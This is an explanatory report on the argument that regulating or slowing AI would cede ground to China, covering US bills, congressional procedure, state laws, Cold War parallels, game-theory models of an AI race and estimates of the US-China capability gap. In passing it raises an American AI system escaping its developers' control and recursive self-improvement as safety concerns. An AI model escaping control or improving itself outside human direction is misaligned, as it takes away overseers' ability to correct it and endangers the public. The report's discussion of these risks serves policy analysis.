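# The China argument against slowing AI and the partisan fight over AI regulation in the United States

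## The dispute, the parties to it and how a federal AI law is made

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. The next day a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

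Trump's answer is a short version of an argument often made in Washington against proposals for AI rules. The argument starts from race framing, which describes AI development as a race with China that one side will win. It concludes that regulating or slowing American AI while China carries on amounts to unilateral disarmament, so this report calls it the disarmament argument. The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all domains.

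The reporter had asked about two different things, slowing AI and regulating it, and Trump gave one answer to both. He did say "we can put guardrails", but didn't name any. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also told interviewers that weekend that he wanted "some guardrails", as long as the United States kept its edge over China. Some guardrails would slow AI development much more than others.

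### What "regulation" covers

| Measure | What it does | Effect on the pace of American frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reporting | Developers publish their safety plans and tell the government when something goes wrong | Close to none |
| Mandatory testing | The government or an independent auditor examines models for dangerous abilities | Small, unless release has to wait for the result |
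| Licensing | Developers need federal approval before they deploy a model | Depends on how long approval takes and how often the agency refuses |
| Slowdown | Developers deliberately reduce their pace, short of a halt | Lower by design |
| Pause | Developers temporarily halt work on AI above some level of capability | A stop above that level for as long as the pause lasts |
| Ban on superintelligence | The law permanently forbids building it | Little until developers come near the line, then a stop |
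| Preemption | A federal law overrides state laws on the same subject | None, or a slight gain from lighter duties |
| Export controls | The federal government limits sales or transfers of technology abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips | Little direct effect at home; the aim is to slow the foreign buyer |

Testing is the hard case because a rule can delay the deployment of a model without delaying the development of the next one. Suppose a company must wait eight weeks for an evaluator's decision. It loses eight weeks of sales, which would have helped pay for computing power, but its researchers can keep training models and can use the unreleased model in their own work. The wait is a real disadvantage in a contest for customers around the world, but a much smaller one in a contest to build the most capable system, unless the evaluator can refuse release altogether or the rule also applies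 to training.

Several of the bills before Congress in 2026 would slow AI developers relatively little. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced one in July that would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This engineering requirement seems unlikely to delay a laboratory much in competition with a Chinese rival.

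The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 23 September is at the other end. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules, and require federal approval before deployment after that, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Its definition of superintelligence also includes any system capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, so the ban could apply before AI outdid people at everything. The disarmament argument, whether or not it is sound, fits this bill far better than it fits Warner's.

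Some proposals are harder to classify. In November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader that Congress should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people directing the work. The letter, which Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published, does not mention a slowdown, but such a ban would slow any company that had handed much of its research to its own models.

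Preemption, by contrast, removes rules, and it varies in strength. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would override state law only where the two conflict, according to American Legal Blogger's *Congress Takes Aim at AI* (2026). A state-law moratorium goes further and bars states from enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not a federal rule takes their place. A bill can also combine preemption with new duties. The 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and place new obligations on frontier laboratories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

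Export controls, more than any other measure, complicate the idea that the United States must choose between regulating AI and beating China. They are regulation, and they reduce American chipmakers' sales, but their purpose is to keep China behind. A politician can therefore cite the race with China to support one federal rule and oppose another without contradiction.

### The camps

According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, the Trump White House treats leadership in AI as a contest with China and light regulation as the way to win it. Its best-known technology adviser is David Sacks, an investor who served as the White House's AI and crypto "czar" and by September 2026 was co-chairman of its advisory council on science and technology. Sacks replied to the company heads that they set the pace themselves and were free to agree with one another not to build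 superintelligence. The administration does want one large federal AI law, which would preempt state rules. In March 2026 it released a national policy framework that sought to do this, and five House Democrats responded with a bill to counteract it (Nextgov, *Tech bills of the week*, 2026).

Republican populists distrust the technology companies more than they distrust Washington on this subject. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the clearest example. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsor a bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In September they wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Blackburn's draft reflects another populist concern, discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation, and would require providers of high-risk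 systems to undergo audits for it.

A China hawk is someone who treats China as the main rival of the United States and wants policy to preserve American advantage over it. Hawks belong to both parties and disagree with one another. Some conclude that the government should leave American developers alone. Others want stricter limits on chip sales, or think that an untested model is itself a security risk. The label also overlaps with the other labels. Hawley, who proposed in early 2025 to cut American AI research off from China, fits two of them.

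Democrats disagree over how much AI regulation to seek. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one path of cooperation and compromise, which Trahan's draft with Obernolte follows, and another of sweeping regulation. Sanders and Casar speak for progressives who want AI development to stop at a set limit. Not all progressives are as alarmed. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) argued that the government could use existing laws, and suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so quickly.

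The AI companies are also divided. OpenAI contacted congressional offices on 9 September and urged them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Three months earlier, industry groups had joined labour and civil-society groups in opposing the Obernolte-Trahan draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the same draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Safety advocates also tend to be the ones who raise a mutual slowdown, in which the United States slows down only if China does too and each can check the other. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety worries, called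 in September for "mutual slowing" by the two countries and warned that without it they would be running the same dangerous race.

### The route of a bill

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Introducing a bill is easy, but it must then pass a series of veto points, stages at which one person or group can stop it.

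Each chamber first sends a bill to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, and the chair of that committee largely decides whether members ever vote on it. AI has no committee of its own, so AI bills go to different committees depending on what they cover. A Warner bill about AI and the workforce went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions (American Action Forum, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*), while a bill on chip exports would go to Banking in the Senate and Foreign Affairs in the House. The Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the legislation on technology companies, was chaired in 2025 and 2026 by Ted Cruz of Texas. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a photograph of Cruz beside Trump in the Oval Office at the December 2025 signing of an executive order against state AI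 laws. A broad bill in the House may need to pass through several committees, and each can delay it. Lieu has pitched a select committee on AI to House Democratic leaders and Hickenlooper has suggested one for the Senate, while Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, wants a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). A new committee could study AI, but the existing committees would still control AI bills unless Congress also gave the new one the power to send bills to the floor.

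The Speaker and the majority's leadership decide which bills reach the House floor and on what terms. Members can get around them only with a discharge petition, which needs the signatures of a majority of all members. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that in September 2026 some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. Johnson had called AI "a top priority for me and for the Congress", but he signalled that the House would not act on it before leaving for six weeks, a decision that needed no committee or floor vote.

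Most bills in the Senate need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, a step called cloture, so a majority party with fewer than 60 seats needs votes from the other party. Budget bills can avoid this requirement through a procedure called reconciliation, but their provisions must concern spending or revenue, which most AI safety rules do not. Both chambers must pass the same text.

Finally, the bill goes to the president, who can veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) concluded that AI bills from the Congress that convenes in January 2027 under Democratic majorities will have to get past a president who prefers light regulation, a constraint Londono welcomes.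 Hickenlooper thought that Democrats might hold as many as 56 Senate seats, which is four short of the 60 needed to end debate and eleven short of the 67 needed to override a veto.

Congress can make a provision harder to veto by putting it in a bill that nobody wants to see fail. The usual choice is the NDAA, the annual defence authorisation bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress has passed it every year for more than six decades. When Trump vetoed it in December 2020, Congress overrode him, the only override of his first term. But the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiate the final text with the party leadership, and they can drop any provision that threatens the bill. Supporters of preemption tried to include it in the NDAA in late 2025 and failed.

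All these stages favour leaving the law as it is. To pass a federal testing requirement, its sponsors have to persuade a committee chair, the Speaker, 60 senators and normally the president. An opponent who argues that the rule would help China can usually stop it by convincing just the chair, the Speaker, the president or 41 senators. Federal preemption of state laws needs the same votes, so the procedure also protects those laws.

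### Why the states regulate

A state can regulate companies that do business within its borders without permission from Congress. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, but until Congress passes an AI law, there is little federal law for state AI rules to conflict with. Opponents also have fewer ways to block a state bill than a federal one. In most states, one party held the governorship and both chambers in 2025 and 2026, and hardly any state legislature needs a supermajority to end debate.

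California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. In September 2025 its governor signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Companies rarely build separate models for different states, so a rule in one large state tends to shape the models available nationwide. Opponents of state regulation object to one state having this influence, and add that fifty different sets of rules would place a burden on American developers that Chinese developers don't face.

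Most of the state laws at issue fall far short of a slowdown. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers wrote to oppose the preemption provision in the Obernolte-Trahan draft. They said it could override measures on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, on discrimination against workers and homebuyers, and on consumers' privacy. They complained that the provision would remove these protections without a federal framework to replace them.

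Congress had not passed such a framework by the end of September 2026. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure it could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs. President Trump cannot fill the gap alone. He can tighten or loosen chip exports through the Commerce Department under powers Congress has already granted, but he cannot repeal a state law by executive order. His administration can challenge state laws in court, or ask Congress again to preempt them and seek 60 votes in the Senate.

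## The argument that slowing AI means disarming alone

Politicians who make the disarmament argument rarely spell it out, since one sentence about China usually does the job. In full, it has five premises:

1. A lead in AI brings large and lasting military, economic or political advantage.
2. The American lead is small enough to lose.
3. Regulation or a slowdown would cost the United States a significant part of that lead.
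4. China would not slow down in step.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of going fast.

If all five premises hold, the United States should not slow down, and many who make the argument add that it should not regulate AI either. If any one fails, the case is much weaker. For example, if the American lead were five years, the country could spend one of them on safety and still be ahead. If a rule delayed developers by a week, it would hardly matter what China did. Someone who accepts the first four premises can still think that losing control of AI would be worse than living with a Chinese lead.

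Premises 1 and 2 are hard to reconcile, because a lead that can vanish within months seems unlikely to give a lasting advantage. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Abiri finds that this belief assumes that leads last, that oversight slows innovation badly, and that racing without oversight makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, the first because AI capabilities spread too fast for anyone to keep an edge.

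The best answer to Abiri is that if AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, a country that is six months ahead when this begins might turn that short lead into a long one. But fast self-improvement is also the development that worries safety researchers most, so using it to defend premise 1 makes premise 5 harder to defend.

Most speakers rely on two or three of the premises and leave the rest unsaid. David Sacks stated premises 2 and 3 in June 2026, when he warned against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." Vice President JD Vance used premise 3 at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when he said, as quoted by Abiri, that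 "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Three months later, in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Vance came closer to premises 4 and 5. He wondered whether China would pause if the United States did, and whether Americans would end up subject to Chinese AI if China didn't.

Vance also has an objection to regulation that does not depend on any of the five. In September 2026 he said that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). This suspicion about the companies' motives would be just as strong if China had no AI industry.

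### What the winner is supposed to win

Premise 1 covers several kinds of advantage, and the argument changes with the kind a speaker has in mind.

The military version of the argument is the oldest in this debate. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many other technologists signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their most advanced work for six months. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, worried that this would put the country at a "six months to a year disadvantage" and doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on its rivals, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*. TechTarget reported that Rounds said at a Senate hearing soon after that AI would decide all future competition between great powers, and that pausing while competitors leapt ahead was the greater risk. Together, his two statements use all of the argument's premises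 except, perhaps, the second.

Democrats make the military case too. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a resolution in November 2025 affirming the importance of American dominance in AI. Coons warned that China might otherwise strengthen its weapons and its cyberattacks on American industry (Office of Senator Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). His argument relies on premises 1 and 5. A senator can accept both and still vote for a testing law, because neither premise is about the law's drawbacks.

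The economic version of the argument is that regulation would reduce growth and investment. Ted Cruz often compares the United States with Europe. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he argued that the two economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger because Europe regulated the internet heavily and killed its technology industry. This supports premise 3 by analogy, but the evidence is weak, since Cruz names shale oil and gas as the other cause of the gap and does not say how much of it each explains. Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* puts the potential loss from a "safety" mindset at trillions of dollars in near-term investment and tens of trillions in long-term gains. Those would be losses with or without a Chinese rival, so the economic case against regulation can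 stand on its own, though competition with China makes it more urgent.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, made a version of the argument about setting standards in February 2026. "Slowing innovation will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century," he wrote in an opinion article, *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On this view, the country whose systems everyone uses also determines the technical standards and legal habits that develop around them. Liccardo relies on premises 1 and 3, and on something like premise 4 when he adds that no amount of regulation will stop AI development. But he was opposing a proposed moratorium on building data centres, and he ended by asking policymakers to "grab the steering wheel", so he was not calling for the industry to be left alone.

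Complaints from opponents of regulation also provide some evidence against this version of the argument. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that European rules were squeezing American AI companies through the "Brussels Effect", in which firms around the world follow EU law because they want to sell in Europe. Europe does not lead in AI, so a large market seems to be enough to set rules that foreign companies follow.

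Cruz also makes an argument about values. If China wins, he said, "that nation's values are going to be reflected in AI", and the technology will become a tool for surveillance and control. This argument rests on premises 1 and 5, and the fear behind premise 5 is reasonable, given how the Chinese government uses the surveillance technology it already has. But the argument also assumes that the winner controls what it builds. An American system that escaped its developers' control would not reflect American values either, so safety advocates can use Cruz's worry to argue for testing.

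These differences matter when a particular rule comes up. A wait before release mainly reduces sales, which matters a lot in the economic and standard-setting versions but little in the military one, where the stakes are highest. A country can win back customers, though, and it is harder to argue that losing some of them would be worse than a catastrophe. A speaker who shifts between versions can end up combining the stakes of one with the losses described in another, which no single version supports.

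### The phrase and the nuclear freeze

The phrase "unilateral disarmament" comes from the Cold War, when it literally meant one side giving up its weapons whatever the other side did. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament asked the country to renounce its bomb on these terms, and the Labour Party's conference voted for the policy in 1960 before reversing itself a year later. In American politics, hardly anyone with power proposed it, and people used the phrase mostly as an accusation.

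The most prominent target of the accusation was the nuclear freeze campaign. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, drafted a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, introduced a resolution for a mutual and verifiable freeze, followed by reductions. Hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps a million, rallied for disarmament in New York that June. In November voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that put it to a vote.

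Opponents still called the nuclear freeze one-sided. The Soviet Union had already deployed its new SS-20 missiles within range of Western Europe, while NATO's answer, the Pershing II and cruise missiles, would not arrive until late 1983. A freeze in 1982 would have stopped the American missiles and left the Soviet ones in place. President Ronald Reagan argued that a freeze would also remove any Soviet incentive to negotiate reductions, and in March 1983 he called it "a very dangerous fraud". Opponents also worried about compliance, because Congress, the courts and the press would hold the American government to an agreement, but nobody inside the Soviet Union could do the same to the Soviet government. Supporters replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall, and that a freeze would block the next generation of Soviet weapons as well.

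Congress never settled the debate over a nuclear freeze. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace the freeze resolution with one that backed Reagan's approach to arms talks. Democrats gained seats in the midterms, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but only after weeks of amendments, including one under which the freeze would lapse if arms reductions didn't follow. That same month the House voted to release money for the new MX missile. The Republican Senate set the freeze aside that October by 58 to 40.

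In the AI debate too, opponents describe a mutual proposal as unilateral because they expect only one side to comply. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* begins its closing line with "Unilateral disarmament does not work". The phrase fits fairly well for one of the proposals it criticizes, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to outlaw new AI computing capacity in the United States, although the bill would also hold back foreign buyers by banning related exports. The other proposal is a treaty with China modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would not be unilateral at all. The article argues that the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine since the NPT, and that American security guarantees did more than the NPT to keep it that low. The point about security guarantees is plausible, but nine looks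 like a success compared with the 15 to 25 countries that President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 might have the bomb by the 1970s.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives the fullest military version of the argument, which centres on compliance. Dodge and Hochberg expect American courts to enforce an AI agreement while the Chinese Communist Party prevents its enforcement in China, and they cite German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They think China favours AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also doubt that inspectors could check anything useful, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They conclude that the United States should go "as quickly as possible" and deny China advanced chips and the tools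 to make them.

These arguments bear on premise 4 and may be right. They would show that a mutual slowdown is unwise, not that it would be unilateral. Dodge and Hochberg also rely on chips being scarce and traceable enough for Washington to withhold them, while denying that anyone could verify limits on computing power. Both claims can be true, because a seller can refuse to sell without seeing inside the buyer's data centres. But verification looks more feasible if chips are easier to trace.

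Cold War governments also tried stopping on condition that the other side stopped too, a middle course between a treaty and unilateral disarmament. The results were mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union refrained from nuclear tests from late 1958 without a treaty, until the Soviet Union abruptly resumed in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb ever built. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests.

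The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails in one respect, because neither superpower thought that its own warheads might act against it. If an unsafe AI system can harm the country that builds it, slowing down brings that country some benefit even if its rival carries on.

### A two-country game

A simple game-theory model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the United States and China each choose to race or to slow down, and that each would lose 100 in an AI catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if only one does and 5% if neither does. If only one races, it becomes the sole leader and gains v, and the other loses v. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

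Each country's expected loss from catastrophe is then 20 if both race, 15 if only one does, and 5 if both slow. Each therefore scores −20 if both race and −5 if both slow. If only one races, it scores −15 + v and the other scores −15 − v. The tables list the American score first.

With v = 12, leadership is very valuable:

| | China races | China slows |
|---|---|---|
| **US races** | −20, −20 | −3, −27 |
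| **US slows** | −27, −3 | −5, −5 |

The United States does better by racing whether China races (−20 against −27) or slows (−3 against −5). China faces the same choice, so both race and each ends up with −20, when each could have had −5 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

With v = 8:

| | China races | China slows |
|---|---|---|
| **US races** | −20, −20 | −7, −23 |
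| **US slows** | −23, −7 | −5, −5 |

Now each country does best by matching the other. If the other country races, racing is still better (−20 against −23), but if the other slows, slowing is better (−5 against −7). Both countries racing is a stable outcome, and so is both slowing. Which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

With v = 4:

| | China races | China slows |
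|---|---|---|
| **US races** | −20, −20 | −11, −19 |
| **US slows** | −19, −11 | −5, −5 |

Here slowing is better whatever the other side does. Even if China races, the United States loses less by slowing (−19) than by racing too (−20), which raises the risk.

Against a racing rival, a country scores −20 by racing and −15 − v by slowing, so racing scores higher when v is above 5. Against a rival that slows, it scores −15 + v by racing and −5 by slowing, so racing scores higher when v is above 10. In general, a country does better by joining a race if leadership is worth more than the extra expected damage from a second racer, and by starting one if leadership is worth more than the extra expected damage from the first.

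The disarmament argument is correct about slowing alone when v is above 10. But that is also when a verifiable agreement would help the most, since it would move both countries from −20 to −5 and neither would get there without it. Someone who thinks v is 12 and opposes even a mutual slowdown has to believe that no such agreement could hold.

When v is between 5 and 10, the right policy depends on premise 4. Suppose the United States thinks China will slow with probability q. If v = 8, racing scores −20 + 13q on average and slowing scores −23 + 18q, so slowing is better when q is above 60%. Evidence about Chinese intentions could therefore change the right policy at v = 8, but not at v = 12 or v = 4, unless the two countries could bind themselves.

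Small changes in the other numbers matter as much as changes in v. If the loss from a catastrophe is 200, the thresholds double to 10 and 20, and v = 12 no longer makes racing the best choice against a country that slows. If the probability with one racer is 10% instead of 15%, the thresholds swap, and racing is the better choice against a country that slows when v is above 5, but against a racer only when v is above 10. At v = 8 each country would then want to do the opposite of the other, as in a game of chicken. Most of the real dispute is between people who agree on the logic but disagree completely about policy, because some think leadership is worth a great deal and others think a second racer makes disaster much more likely.

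The game also leaves out the United States' lead, which might let it slow a little and stay in first place, and which gives it more to lose than a country that starts level with its rival. Each side in the game can only race or slow, with no options in between.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team has some skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals the safety level it chose. A team scores 1 if its own AI arrives safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus e if a rival's AI arrives safely, where e is the enmity between the teams.

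If two teams know each other's skill and the first leads by 0.2, the second can overtake it only by cutting safety to just below s − 0.2, where s is the leader's safety level. The second team would then score about s − 0.2, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. It holds back as long as s is at most 0.2/e. If enmity is total (e = 1), the leader can set safety no higher than 0.2 without being overtaken, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

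Both sides of the American debate can draw on this model. A bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, which is a reason to hold China back with export controls. But greater enmity makes everyone less careful, and enmity in this model is close to premise 5, the belief that the other side's victory would be terrible. The race therefore becomes more dangerous as both governments hold that belief more firmly. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, more teams also raise the danger and, surprisingly, so does more information about rivals' capabilities. The result about information applies to a race that nobody can leave, so it is not a reason to reject inspections under an agreement to slow down.

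Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot help anyone decide whether to believe premise 1, because they assume from the start that the first AI will be powerful enough to transform the world.

### From "do not halt alone" to "do not regulate"

Dario Amodei, whose essay started the September 2026 argument over a slowdown, wrote on 6 December that the United States should pause AI development only as part of a global move that included China, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He rated the chances of China joining as "very low" but thought it worth trying, because a global pause might give safety researchers an extra year or two. He still favours controls at home. He finds it more realistic that democracies will adopt security and export measures that constrain China, while China limits its own AI because the technology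 threatens the Communist Party.

Amodei can accept the first four premises, at least about a pause, and still support regulation, because opposing a unilateral halt does not mean opposing all rules. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) similarly argues that the United States can have a national security interest in AI safety without trusting China or slowing its own development.

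In Washington, people often argue both that a moratorium on AI would lose the United States its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Speaker Mike Johnson said both on 15 September, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. The first claim may well be true, but it does not support the second, because reporting duties, testing and licensing all lie between a moratorium and self-regulation. Qi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to stay ahead of China but also wanted AI laboratories to answer for what they create.

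In the game, if v = 12, the case most favourable to the disarmament argument, and both countries are racing, each scores −20. If Congress then passed a testing law that lowered the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 18% but created a 10% chance that China would become sole leader, the United States would gain 2 points from the lower risk of catastrophe and lose 1.2 from the chance of losing the lead, for a score of −19.2. Slowing down outright would give it −27. The law would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead rose above about 17%.

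Opponents of regulation reply, with good reason, that nobody passes just one rule. In the example, a second law that lowers the risk by one more point and adds another 10% chance of a Chinese lead would do more harm than good. Sacks was worried about this accumulation in January 2026 when he complained of "1,200 different AI laws in the states", as Fortune (2026) reported. Thierer shared the concern, describing American companies as caught between European and Californian mandates. A legislator who considers each bill alone could approve every one and end up with a set of laws that nobody would have chosen. The objection is stronger against fifty sets of rules than against one, and Sacks himself told Fox Business that he wanted "one rulebook" from Congress.

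The other half of the reply is that delays compound. Models now help to build their successors, so time lost on one generation may also be time lost on the next. Rounds seems to have had something like this in mind in 2023, when he thought a six-month pause could mean losing as much as a year. But a single delay need not grow. If capability doubles every six months in both countries, a developer that loses three months once will stay three months behind where it would have been, unless the delay also deprives it of the sales or computing power it needed for the next model.

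Repeated delays, however, could erase the American lead. Anthropic announced in late November that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Suppose a law required the same of every American developer, each produced four such models a year, and every day of waiting delayed the next model by a day. The United States would lose eight weeks a year. If China lost none, a lead of six to nine months would be gone in three to five years. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since researchers have other work to do in the meantime, but the disarmament argument needs this kind of calculation.

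## How large the American lead is and what regulation costs it

David Sacks said in June 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China. Independent testers who measured the gap in months that year found a similar lead, but other widely quoted figures suggested it was close to zero. The figures differ mostly because they come from different tests and different methods of combining the results into a single number.

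### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one capability index. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests and keeps some of them private. Britain's AI Security Institute has concentrated on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Press articles report three more estimates. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) covered Stanford University's annual survey, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) covered an analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), a column by the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), gives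 scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Period | What it compares | American or closed-model lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| The Next Web, on Stanford | Spring 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
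| CAISI | April 2026 | American frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| ChinaTechNews, on Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | American and Chinese models | 6% |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Closed and open-weight models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| 祁, on Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18 index points (65 against 47) |

Percentages are the least useful of these measures. Abiri writes that the gap fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures come from an earlier Stanford survey, which took them from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. If leading models score around 1,400, a 2% gap is 28 points, and by the usual formula voters prefer the stronger model about 54% of the time. But Arena scores have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every score would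 cut the gap to 1.2% without changing any votes. A close vote is also weak evidence about which model is better at breaking into a network or designing a chip. Business Today (2026) quoted the 2026 survey's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed", but tests of harder work don't support this.

CAISI's estimate comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the model's chance of success at 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), so a model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI then plots the strongest models of each country by release date, draws a trend line through each group, and measures how many months the Chinese line is behind the American one.

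On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds were about twelve times those of the Chinese model. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of only about two months. In CAISI's runs, too, the model came close to GPT-5.5 on public tests, scoring 97% against 100% on a set of competition mathematics and 90% against 96% on graduate-level science questions. But it scored only 44% against 78% on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, and 46% against 79% on a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders had seen. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately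 or not, so the private tests are better evidence. CAISI also committed to its list of tests in advance, which partly answers the suspicion that an American agency would pick tests that favor American models.

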